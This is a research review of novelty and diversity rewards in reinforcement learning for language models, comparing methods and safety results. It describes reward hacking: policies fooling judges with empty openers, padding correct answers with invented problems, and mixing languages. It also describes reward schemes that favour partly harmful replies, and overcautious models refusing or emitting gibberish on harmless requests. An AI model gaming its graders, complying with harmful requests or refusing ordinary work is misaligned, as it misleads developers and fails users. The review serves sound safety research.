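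A common shortcut is to reward problems of the right difficulty. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains models to write maths problems, code puzzles and software bugs that another model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. This suits GRPO, which needs a mix of right and wrong answers. Even this shortcut requires many attempts at each problem, which the paper aims to keep out of the training loop. Mixed results also don't guarantee that there is anything to learn, since a model guessing the results of coin tosses will be right about half the time however long it trains.

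The observer can also be a separate student. *UCO* (2025) trains a tutoring model and measures progress partly by the probability a fixed student model assigns to correct answers. A tutor could raise that probability by stating the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) finds that whether a reward for learning favours teaching over giving the answer depends on how the designer measures learning. It also warns that a tutor trained with one fixed student may adapt to that student's mistakes.

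Using a frozen student to judge novelty also lets the same good explanation earn the full reward repeatedly, because the student retains nothing between conversations. Repeated explanations would earn less only if the student kept what it learned, and the designer would then have to train a second model alongside the first.

### Training against a judge

Asking a judge for a score takes much less compute than measuring learning, but the policy can exploit the judge. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that if a task generator is trained to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting, the judge's ratings may stop being a good guide to what is interesting.

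Judges of other qualities have already failed this way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge ended up writing only empty openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge consistently rewarded. A judge of interestingness would probably be easier to fool, because it would have no reference solution to compare responses with, as this judge did.

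A stronger judge may help. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a policy that learned to exploit a 3-billion-parameter judge with very long replies, needless questions and repetition of earlier turns. A reward based on length led to other exploits. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. But the policy had never trained against Claude, so it could not have learned to exploit Claude's own weaknesses.

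The instructions to the judge can also favour strangeness. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewards a model partly for novelty, which a language-model judge assesses by looking for unusual or rare combinations of concepts. The model could produce these by pairing nouns at random. The researchers stop training early, in part to keep the language fluent.

Even an honest judgement of interestingness can conflict with accuracy. In *Interestingness First Classifiers*, Sato (2025) had a language model choose which measurements to use for predicting whether a room is occupied. The model selected humidity over carbon dioxide because humidity's link with occupancy is less obvious, although carbon dioxide gives nearly perfect predictions. Sato wanted this trade-off, but someone asking a chatbot for advice generally wouldn't.

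OMNI avoids most of these problems because the judge only chooses the tasks, and the agent earns its reward by completing them. A language model could train the same way, with a judge selecting maths problems and a checker scoring the answers. The policy would then gain nothing by sounding interesting. But it could exploit the judge if it also wrote the problems and earned a reward for those the judge rated interesting. In that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining the judge on new human ratings as often as necessary, which means paying people to keep identifying what the policy has learned to exploit.

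## Does requiring a good answer stop the reward from favouring bad ones?

Requiring a good answer helps, but only against the faults that the check can detect. If only correct answers can earn a novelty bonus, an unusual failure can't outscore a success. But the usual check in maths covers only the final answer, and models have learned to answer correctly and then add unrelated text to look different. Checking the whole response is better, though a large enough novelty bonus can still outweigh that check.

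### Ways to combine the two rewards

A designer can add novelty to quality, multiply the two, cap the novelty bonus, phase it out during training, or use a *quality gate*, a condition that an output must meet before its novelty is rewarded. The table applies each rule to three answers with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Good but ordinary (quality 0.9, novelty 0.2) | Poor but strange (quality 0.3, novelty 1.0) | Good and new (quality 0.8, novelty 0.7) |
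|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.10 | 1.30 | **1.50** |
| Multiply | 0.18 | 0.30 | **0.56** |
| Add, with novelty capped at 0.2 | **1.10** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Add, after novelty has faded to nothing | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Add, if quality is at least 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.30 | **1.50** |

Adding and multiplying both rank the poor answer above the ordinary one. Multiplying blocks an answer only if its quality is zero, so it works as a gate with a checker that gives wrong answers 0, but not with a reward model that gives partial credit. The cap keeps the ordinary answer from ranking below the poor one, but gives the new answer no advantage over the ordinary one. Only the gate ranks the new answer first and the poor one last, because the threshold happens to lie between their quality scores.

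Designers often combine these rules. Dai and colleagues, for example, capped their bonus for improbable wording and also had to switch it off partway through training.

### Adding or multiplying?

Li and colleagues tested both rules on chat with Llama-3.1-8B. DARLING multiplies each rollout's reward-model score by the share of other rollouts that differ from it in meaning. For the additive version, they first standardised the two scores, because otherwise the one with the larger scale would dominate. The first three columns of results are percentage win rates, and the last is the number of distinct answers out of ten.

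| Reward | General chat | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | **33.9** | 2.08 |
| Quality + novelty | 53.2 | **69.2** | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality × novelty | **55.2** | 68.8 | 31.1 | **5.49** |

Multiplying did slightly better on general chat, and the other differences between the two rules were small. Li and colleagues chose multiplying mainly because it doesn't require tuning a weight or adjusting scales.

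Multiplying the quality score by the novelty share can erase the quality signal. If all eight rollouts mean the same thing, each has a novelty share of 0 and gets a reward of 0. The policy then can't learn which of the eight was best, even if some were right and others wrong. When scores are negative, multiplying also favours common answers over equally bad unique ones, because a score of −2 becomes −0.5 for a common answer with a share of 0.25 but stays at −2 for a unique one.

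When a diversity term is added to the reward, the result depends heavily on the term's weight. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tried weights of 1, 10 and 100 on a diversity term without a gate. The smallest weight made answers only modestly more varied. The larger two made them much more varied but lowered accuracy on general tests when the model was generating varied answers.

### When every answer is right

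GRPO can undo the designer's chosen balance because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies even a tiny bonus when every answer is correct. If four correct answers earn 1 and one of them also gets a novelty bonus of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.0043. The answer with the bonus then has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58, as in the earlier divisor example.

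There are two simple fixes. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds the bonus after GRPO has normalised the task reward. DARLING instead subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The table compares the two fixes, first with four right answers and then with one of the ordinary answers wrong.

| Scheme | All right: new answer | All right: others | One wrong: new answer | One wrong: other right answers | One wrong: wrong answer |
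|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before GRPO | **+1.73** | **−0.58** | +0.59 | +0.57 | −1.73 |
| Bonus added after normalisation | +0.01 | 0 | +0.59 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| No division | +0.0075 | −0.0025 | +0.26 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The bonus hardly matters under any scheme when one of the four answers is wrong. When all four are right, both fixes keep the bonus's effect in proportion to its size. Capping the bonus wouldn't do this, because the division cancels out the bonus's scale.

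Li and colleagues dropped the division partly because reward models are noisy. If a reward model scores four equally good replies at 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the division gives the lowest and highest advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. Without it, their advantages are −0.01 and +0.01. With the semantic reward, dropping the division raised the win rate on general chat from 51.6% to 55.2%, as well as increasing variety, as described earlier.

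Without the division, a common correct answer still loses a little probability whenever a more novel one appears in the same group. If the bonus is instead added after normalisation, no answer in an all-correct group has a negative advantage.

### Rewarding only correct answers

ExTra gives each correct answer a bonus that depends on its nearest neighbour in an embedding space:

bonus = 1 − highest cosine similarity to a stored or sibling answer, if correct; 0 if wrong

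The stored answers are the six most recent correct answers to the same problem, and the siblings are the other answers in the group. Wrong answers get no reward, so that the policy has no incentive to produce new kinds of wrong answers.

ExTra also has a method for problems on which every answer is wrong. It takes the model's partial solution with the lowest average entropy and has the model continue from there. In a test on 600 partial solutions, entropy had a weak negative correlation with the chance of success (−0.23). The table shows average results for Qwen3-1.7B on six maths benchmarks.

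| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| With continued partial solutions | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| With the novelty bonus | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| With both | **52.0** | **73.2** |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain. As in many of these comparisons, small contests strongly affect the average. About three-quarters of the full method's gain in average pass@16 comes from solving nine more problems across two 30-problem contests.

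The size of the bonus still mattered with the correctness gate in place. With both methods in use, raising the bonus weight from 1 to 5 lowered pass@1 from 52.0% to 41.6% and pass@16 from 73.2% to 60.9%. Both of the lower scores were below ordinary GRPO's. A small calculation suggests why. If three of six answers are right, each right answer has a GRPO advantage of +1. A right answer whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.8 gets an extra 0.2 at a weight of 1, but an extra 1 at a weight of 5, as much as it gets for being right.

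In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine three safeguards in their method, DIVER. They cap the bonus, reduce its weight during training and give it only to correct answers. They tried two measures of novelty: how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the others, and the share of its formulas that no other answer contains.

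With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER averaged 42.3% on maths benchmarks with the wording measure and 43.0% with the formula measure, which was built for maths. A variant of GRPO averaged 40.7%. On three tests outside maths, DIVER averaged 58.4% with the wording measure and 56.5% with the formula measure, and the GRPO variant averaged 55.2%.

DIVER's ablation gives the most direct evidence for limiting the novelty bonus to correct answers. When every answer could earn the bonus, accuracy on the test problems fell sharply. Responses also became extremely long, because longer answers earned larger bonuses. A length penalty controlled the length but did not restore accuracy. Limiting the bonus to correct answers solved both problems.

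This result also casts doubt on a theoretical guarantee in the same paper. DIVER presents a proof that its bonus can't change which policy is best, because the bonus rewards step-by-step changes in diversity, a technique called potential-based reward shaping. But those changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer, so a more diverse answer still earns a larger total bonus. The guarantee requires that total to be the same for every answer, which it isn't here.

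### Rewarding only wrong answers

A bonus given only for correct answers doesn't help with problems the model never solves. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), which introduced i-MENTOR (called IMAGINE in the paper's current version), therefore rewards novelty only in incorrect answers. This directs exploration towards hard problems, and the total bonus shrinks as the model makes fewer mistakes. Like ExTra, the method adds the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages, so the comparison between right and wrong answers stays intact. The paper describes its rewards as dense, stable and efficient to compute.

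If one of four answers is right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. A novelty bonus of 0.2 raises that only to −0.38, so the wrong answer is still penalised. If all four are wrong, the ordinary advantages are zero, so the bonus is the only signal and could favour the most erratic answer.

In DIVER's ablation, giving the bonus only to errors led to worse accuracy and much longer responses, as did giving it to every answer. This doesn't show that i-MENTOR fails, because DIVER adds its bonus before GRPO's division and uses a measure of novelty that was evidently easy to raise by writing more, whereas i-MENTOR uses random network distillation. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that simply combining a novelty reward with the task reward can distort what a model learns. They suggest separate policies for exploring and for performing the task, which Punjwani and Goldblum later tested.

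### Using the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model without an answer key. It treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct and rewards every rollout that agrees. This can lead to an extreme loss of variety. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Afterwards, its pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems were both 16.7%, so it solved the same five problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25.

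Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote but adds novelty within fixed bands:

- an answer that agrees with the majority earns between 0.5 and 1
- an answer that disagrees earns between −1 and −0.5
- a response without a valid final answer earns −1

Novelty determines an answer's place within its band. It depends on how much the answer's reasoning differs, in an embedding space, from the average in its band and from its closest match among all the answers. Because the bands don't overlap, a minority answer can't score higher than a majority one, however novel it is. Zhou and colleagues still reward novelty among minority answers, to keep the policy from settling on a few common mistakes and to give it a chance of finding a right answer it has been missing.

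The next table gives pass@1 and pass@16, in per cent, after training without labels on 500 easier problems.

| Training | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority vote only (TTRL) | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 12.1 / 27.0 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL | **19.0 / 43.2** | **16.1 / 41.9** |

The third row matters because EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and a higher limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. On the 2024 contest, nearly all the improvement depended on the novelty reward. But when Zhou and colleagues trained on the AIME problems themselves, the novelty reward accounted for only about a fifth of the gain in pass@16 over TTRL, and the other two changes mattered more.

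The majority answer used as the anchor may be wrong. If five of eight rollouts answer 14 and three answer 12, every 14 outscores every 12, even if 12 is right. The policy would then learn several different arguments for a wrong answer. The bands also guarantee only that majority answers score higher than minority ones, so a minority answer can still be reinforced. Suppose 4 of 32 rollouts form the majority and the average reward in each band is at its midpoint. The overall mean is then −0.56, so the most novel minority answer, at −0.5, is above average and becomes more likely. This fits the aim of exploring when the model is unsure, but it makes the gate weakest when the vote is least decisive.

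### Text after the correct answer

An answer key doesn't solve the problem either. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes what happened when its method, DQO, combined a final-answer checker with a reward for responses whose embeddings span a large volume.

In one school maths problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver ones, and the task is to find how many coins she has altogether. The model correctly worked out that she has 40 silver coins and 110 in total. It then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5, and began to solve that too. The checker had already found the right answer, so the extra text brought no penalty, and it moved the response away from the others in the embedding space.

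The researchers first tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that straying from the subject would reduce the bonus. The model then padded its responses with material that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunch and breaks over five days, it correctly answered 5. It then invented a problem about how long Bobby must walk his dog if the dog eats seven meals, and answered 14 minutes.

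A reward model that scored the whole response, including anything after the answer, finally worked. The DQO paper therefore uses one even for maths, and lists this as a limitation because much training on reasoning tasks relies on simple answer checkers.

Scoring the whole response doesn't protect quality if the reward for novelty is too large. DQO adds its diversity term to the quality score and has no gate. Cutting the weight on its identity matrix to a tenth made answers to everyday instructions more varied but lowered their average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. (Elsewhere the paper gives 5.92 for the usual setting, which would still mean a large drop.) Halving the weight raised the share of distinct words from 0.28 to 0.37 and raised quality slightly, to 6.72.

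The size of the rewards explains the collapse. During training, DQO scales the quality score so that its maximum is about 1. With the identity matrix at a tenth of its usual weight, a completely distinct response earns 2.12 more than a fourth copy. A response can therefore gain more by being different than by improving from worthless to excellent. The reward model still scores bad writing lower, but the penalty is too small to offset the gain from being different.

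### A threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* puts a gate in front of the diversity bonus for open-ended requests, where no checker can mark an answer right or wrong. A single threshold for every request wouldn't work well, since a reward model may give generally higher scores to some kinds of request than to others. The method, MoDA, therefore has the original model answer each prompt five times and sets the threshold from those scores:

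threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3, so an answer can earn the diversity bonus while scoring below the original model's average of 4. A separate quality reward still favours better answers, but it levels off at scores well above the threshold.

During training, the model writes six answers, each under a numbered role such as "You are role 3". An answer that passes the gate earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five. MoDA also penalises excessive length, language switching and formatting errors. Without a role, the model returns to single-answer behaviour, which is useful for questions with one right answer.

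The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning. Accuracy is the average score on seven general tests, measured without roles. Diversity is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts, measured with roles. DivPO trains on pairs of responses in which the preferred one is good and unusual.

| Training | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 0.132 |
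| DARLING | 57.9% | 0.203 |
| DivPO | 66.2% | 0.274 |
| MoDA | **73.2%** | **0.482** |

MoDA's bonus also rewards embedding distance, so the last column favours it. The rise was smaller when measured with a separately trained classifier of differences, from 0.400 to 0.472, though MoDA still came first. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the model named 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training.

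But the gate wasn't enough on its own. Without the language penalty, quality sometimes fell because the model mixed languages, much as it had under the reward for unshared word sequences. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, it began its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...", which neither the penalties nor the reward model discouraged. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing those phrases raised the score to only 3.3, so they explain roughly two-fifths of the drop.

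Another example shows that a different answer can fit the request less well. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After MoDA, each of the six roles named a different book, including *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Night Fire*. The last is a crime novel that probably appears on few such lists, and a general reward model may not have learned that.

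### What the check examines

| Method | What can earn a novelty reward | What the check examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExTra, DIVER | correct answers | the final answer | bad reasoning, text after the answer |
| i-MENTOR | wrong answers | the final answer | whether a mistake was promising |
| EVOL-RL | majority and minority answers, in separate bands | agreement with the vote | an error that most rollouts share |
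| MoDA | answers above the prompt's threshold | reward-model score, length, language, format | flaws that the reward model doesn't penalise |

How much a correct-only gate protects also depends on how easily a bad answer can pass by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a nonsensical argument reaches the right letter a quarter of the time. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 60% of the time and has a novelty of 0.1, while nonsense has a novelty of 1. The average reward, counting the bonus only when the answer is correct, is then:

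| Weight of the bonus | Sound reasoning | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66** | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 | **0.25 × 6 = 1.50** |

Nonsense is the better strategy at the higher weight, even though wrong answers never earn a bonus. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess there is right about once in 1,000 tries, and nonsense would earn an average reward of only 0.006 even at a weight of 5.

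A bonus given only to correct answers doesn't necessarily ruin the reasoning. Another language model ranked DIVER's maths solutions against those of the original model and other training methods on completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. Padding and nonsense should have lowered those rankings, so DIVER's modest, shrinking bonus seems to have avoided the worst effects.

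A stricter checker excludes more bad answers, though not all of them. Lean rejects lucky guesses and faulty arguments, but it would still accept a valid proof padded with comments.

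## Does novelty seeking push models towards strange, evasive or boundary-testing outputs?

Novelty rewards have produced strange output in several training runs, but no published study appears to have measured a model's safety before and after training with one. The case for expecting evasive or boundary-testing output rests mainly on the argument that a novelty reward moves a model towards outputs its graders judge least reliably. Evidence from related methods is mixed. In one set of tests, fine-tuning that preserved variety left models somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions. In another, a more varied starting model ended up with a better balance between safety and refusal.

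### The argument from grader coverage

The argument has four steps:

1. A novelty reward pays less for good answers that are common, so more of the reward goes to rare ones.
2. Reward models and safety training have covered few of these rare outputs.
3. Graders make more mistakes on outputs unlike those they learned from.
4. More mistakes therefore earn a reward, and training makes such outputs more likely.

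Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of familiar outputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If a novelty reward raises the unfamiliar share from 5% to 50%, wrongly accepted outputs rise from 1.45% to 5.5% of the total, although the grader hasn't changed. The table adds two cases, also with assumed numbers, in which the rise is smaller or absent.

| Case | Unfamiliar share | Error rate on unfamiliar outputs | Outputs wrongly accepted | Share of those errors that are unfamiliar |
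|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the novelty reward | 5% | 10% | 1.45% | 34% |
| After it | 50% | 10% | **5.5%** | **91%** |
| After it, with a grader retrained on the new outputs | 50% | 2% | 1.5% | 67% |
| After it, with a grader equally accurate on both | 50% | 1% | 1% | 50% |

A novelty reward can also make each mistake more rewarding relative to common good replies. Suppose a model trained with DARLING writes eight replies. Six make the same good point, one makes another good point, and one is a bad reply that the reward model overrates. If all eight score 0.9 for quality, each of the six gets only 0.26 because it differs from just two of the other seven, while the bad reply differs from all seven and gets the full 0.9.

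Some evidence supports the middle steps. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites research in which reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently on unfamiliar input, so high accuracy on familiar text does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Safety training seems to have gaps too. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models protected some demographic groups less than others. It suggests that safety data concentrate on well-known harms and underrepresent others, such as abuse aimed at disabled people. When outputs were borderline, its estimates of harmful compliance also depended strongly on the choice of judge, and a boundary-testing model would produce many such outputs.

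Rewarding a model's mistakes can affect its behavior beyond the task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in narrow subjects. The model became increasingly misaligned in general, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Because those graders rewarded wrong answers on purpose, the result doesn't show what happens when a mostly accurate grader lets a few more errors through.

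### Where the argument can fail

The argument is weakest between its first two steps, because an output can be new to the policy's current batch and still be familiar to the grader. When DARLING's model recommended Bellroy instead of Amazon for a leather wallet, it named a shop that probably appears often in an ordinary reward model's training data. Much of the variety these methods restore was already present in the original model. The argument is stronger when outputs are compared with everything the policy has ever written, or with all human work, because the policy then runs out of familiar options.

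The grader may also undervalue unfamiliar outputs rather than overvalue them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites evidence that reward models penalize non-standard dialects such as African American English. If a grader undervalues unfamiliar outputs, its score pulls the policy back towards familiar ones, and training rejects good answers.

Some checkers are about equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar work. Lean, for example, checks every step of a proof by the same rules, however odd the proof looks. By this argument, novelty rewards are safer in formal mathematics than in conversation.

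The cap used by Dai and colleagues and the multiplication used by Li and colleagues both limit the reward for an output that the grader scores as bad. But neither helps when the grader scores a bad output as good, because that output still receives its novelty bonus.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also finds a grader's mistakes, but it does nothing to discourage the policy from repeating one, as a novelty reward does. If the overrated reply in the earlier example spread to six of the eight rollouts, its reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.26. The policy might then settle on many small exploits instead of one large one. That could be worse for developers, who are more likely to notice one trick repeated in every output than a hundred tricks that each appear occasionally.

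Repetition is a common way to exploit a grader. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that training Qwen3-4B directly on its own verdicts raised a measure of repeated word sequences in its writing from 11.51 to 13.58. With the paper's full method, which includes a small novelty bonus, the figure was 7.52. The paper attributes this to its curriculum and to comparing responses in pairs, so the bonus may have contributed little.

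### Strange output

This risk is the best documented of the three. As described earlier, models trained with novelty rewards have switched languages, added commentary to finished solutions and started unrelated problems after correct answers.

But strange output also appears without a novelty reward. The model that *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained on its own verdicts inserted non-English tokens into its stories. One printed story breaks into stray symbols in its opening sentence, probably where a newspaper's name should be. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) retrained a version of Mistral-7B with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The model became overcautious and learned to answer some harmless requests with gibberish.

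A weak check is therefore enough to produce strange output, and a novelty reward adds to the incentive to exploit that check. Developers can usually spot the strange output by reading samples, which is how Li and colleagues found the padding.

### Evasive output

Evasion could mean that a model comments on a task instead of doing it, reasons in ways people can't follow, or refuses requests it should answer. The evidence differs for each.

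The commentary seen so far came after a finished solution, so it wasted the reader's time but didn't replace the work. A model gains nothing by avoiding the problem when a checker requires a right answer. A model that writes essays or research plans can more easily discuss the task instead of doing it, because nothing forces it to reach a result.

A novelty bonus could plausibly make a model's reasoning harder to read if the bonus covers the whole rollout but the grader checks only the answer. Grading only the answer is common, and even Kim and colleagues' safety reward depended on the final answer alone. Adding a novelty bonus to such a reward could encourage odd shorthand or a mixture of languages in the unchecked reasoning. It is unclear how often this happens. DIVER's maths solutions ranked well for logic and relevance, but they were judged by a language model, not by a person trying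 to follow the reasoning.

Needless refusal seems more likely to come from too little variety than from too much. In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts and rewarded safe replies. The reward soon reached its maximum, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests as well. They point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could easily earn this reward by refusing without thinking, remarking that cocktails are sweet, or returning a blank reply.

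A novelty reward based on meaning would discourage a policy from giving the same refusal every time. One based on wording might only teach it to refuse in new words. Two studies of refusal wording give different impressions of whether that matters:

- In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers wrote 15 refusal statements in different tones and used them in place of a stock phrase in the training data. The trained model answered more requests that merely sounded harmful, though still fewer than a model trained on explanations with no refusal statement at all.
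- *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) compared nine models and found that those with more uniform refusals were generally more secure. Three phrases accounted for 93% of Claude 3's refusals.

The results are compatible because the earlier study measured resistance to harmful requests and the later one measured needless refusal. The comparison of nine models also can't show that uniform wording made any of them secure, because a developer's careful training may produce both good security and consistent phrasing.

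### Boundary-testing output

A well-trained model usually refuses harmful requests, so a reply that complies is unusual. Whether a novelty reward favours that reply depends on how the safety score treats partial harm.

Kim and colleagues' safety reward gives partial credit. A moderation system scores each reply's harm from 0 to 1 on several topics. A reply gets the full reward of 1 if its highest score is below 0.1, and otherwise gets 1 minus that score. Kim and colleagues didn't use a novelty reward, but a designer could multiply their reward by DARLING's share. Suppose seven of eight replies refuse, in what the classifier considers the same way, and one gives partial help with a harm score of 0.8. Each advantage below is the reply's reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

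| Reply | Safety reward | Advantage | Safety reward × share that differ | Advantage with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven refusals | 1 | +0.10 | 1 × 1/7 = 0.14 | −0.007 |
| The partly helpful reply | 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.2 × 7/7 = 0.20 | **+0.05** |

The safety reward alone strongly discourages the harmful reply, but the product encourages it. This holds for any lone reply with a harm score below about 0.86. If every unsafe reply got a safety reward of 0, its product would also be 0 and the refusals would score higher.

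A designer can avoid the problem by giving no novelty reward to replies below the full safety score, or to any reply to a harmful prompt. It would also help if the classifier distinguished between refusals that explain the danger, suggest a helpline or offer a legal alternative. The policy could then earn novelty rewards by varying its refusals while staying safe.

Researchers could settle how much this matters by training two copies of a safety-trained model on the same data, one with a novelty reward and one without, and then testing both copies and the original on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. *XTC* (2026), which introduces a way of sampling more varied text from a finished model, also asks for tests on harmful prompts, warning that any method that adds variety can also add variety to spam or disinformation.

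Researchers also use such rewards deliberately in automated safety testing, as in *DACE* (2026), to widen the range of prompts that draw unwanted output.

### Safety tests after diversity-preserving fine-tuning

The closest measurements come from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) compared the usual training loss with several designed to preserve variety.

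The usual loss is −log p for each token of an example answer, which keeps pushing the model towards certainty. The paper's own loss, TOFU, gives more weight to tokens the model gives a low probability. With the paper's settings, the weight is about 1.3 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.004 for one with a probability of 90%. TOFU also computes the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so a model that is already fairly confident gets a smaller push. Focal loss uses only the weighting, and GEM uses only the sharpening.

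They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from each of two sets, Malicious Instruct and HarmBench, with ten replies per request. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of replies that did not refuse. The table covers the two models that already had safety training. Each cell lists Qwen3-8B first and Phi-4-14B second. The last two columns are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

| Loss | Distinct answers out of ten | Malicious Instruct | HarmBench |
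|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6.5 / 5.8 | 54.4 / **49.3** | 82.2 / **79.4** |
| Focal | 7.4 / 7.1 | **54.3** / 52.8 | **79.2** / 81.2 |
| GEM | 7.6 / 7.2 | 61.9 / 56.7 | 83.4 / 82.2 |
| TOFU | **7.9 / 7.5** | 56.8 / 52.4 | 79.5 / 81.7 |

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU doesn't increase attack success in these models, but their figures are slightly less reassuring. On Malicious Instruct, the success rate rose by 2.4 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Phi. On HarmBench, it fell by 2.7 points for Qwen and rose by 2.3 for Phi. With 100 prompts per test, changes of this size could easily be chance. GEM's increases of 7.5 and 7.4 points on Malicious Instruct are less likely to be chance, though its increases on HarmBench were much smaller.

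TOFU's answers were more varied than GEM's, yet its attack success rate was lower in all four comparisons. The way a method adds variety may therefore affect attack success more than the amount it adds.

The other four models were of little use for this question because they followed between 86% and 98% of the Malicious Instruct requests after ordinary fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase. Even the two guarded models failed to decline about half of those requests and four-fifths of the HarmBench ones. The tests compared the losses with one another and didn't include the models before fine-tuning, so they can't show how much safety the fine-tuning itself removed. The results may also be weak evidence about a model with strong safeguards still in place.

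An average attack success rate can also hide the most likely effect of variety, which is that repeated attempts succeed on more prompts. Suppose one model always complies with half of a set of harmful prompts and always refuses the rest, while another complies half the time on every prompt. Both have an attack success rate of 50%. But if a user tries each prompt ten times, the first model gives a harmful reply to half the prompts and the second to 99.9% of them. The share of prompts that get at least one harmful reply in k tries is pass@k applied to harm, and novelty rewards are often meant to raise pass@k while leaving pass@1 about the same. Safety tests of varied models should therefore report this share as well as the average.

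### More variety before safety training

Kim and colleagues found a case where variety helped. Their method, TARS, trains a model to reason about whether a request is harmful before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples of reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, using a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate helpfulness reward for harmless ones.

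Kim and colleagues compared a light version of the first stage of training (three passes through the data at a low learning rate) with a heavy version (six passes at a rate about three times as high). The light version left the model's output more varied. They then tested the models for resistance to four kinds of attack on HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours, and for willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Safety and willingness usually trade off, but the lightly trained model reached better combinations of the two after reinforcement learning. The paper shows this improvement as curves and doesn't summarise it in one number.

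They attribute the gain partly to the model exploring more ways to help on harmless prompts. This makes sense, because if the model refuses in every rollout, training can't reinforce a careful answer that would have earned a higher reward.

The result is limited evidence about novelty rewards because the variety came from lighter fine-tuning, which also meant less imitation of DeepSeek-R1, and the reinforcement learning didn't reward variety. It supports keeping a model varied until safety training can select among its replies, but it doesn't show that the model should still be rewarded for variety during that training.

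### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) raised a broader worry, a tension between control and creativity, before novelty rewards were common in language models. In ordinary training, a designer rewards something close to the desired result, while in open-ended search the designer rewards something indirect, such as novelty or survival, and hopes that good results will follow. The paper's main example is evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence and people who use birth control.

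Ecoffet and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether the tension can be resolved, but they don't claim that control is impossible. Breeders tamed foxes within 30 generations, whereas the cane toads released in Australia damaged the environment without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

How strongly their argument applies to a language model depends on how much of the model's reward is indirect. If the novelty bonus is a tenth the size of the task reward, the designer keeps most of the usual control, provided GRPO doesn't magnify the bonus. A model rewarded only for novelty would be much closer to the systems they describe.

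Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a useful test called selective discovery, in which a search must find good solutions in some cells of a MAP-Elites grid without ever finding good ones in a forbidden set of cells. A language-model version could reward varied chemistry explanations and count how often training produces a competent answer in a prohibited category. That would measure boundary-testing during training, including harmful answers that the policy discovered and later dropped, which tests on the finished model would miss.

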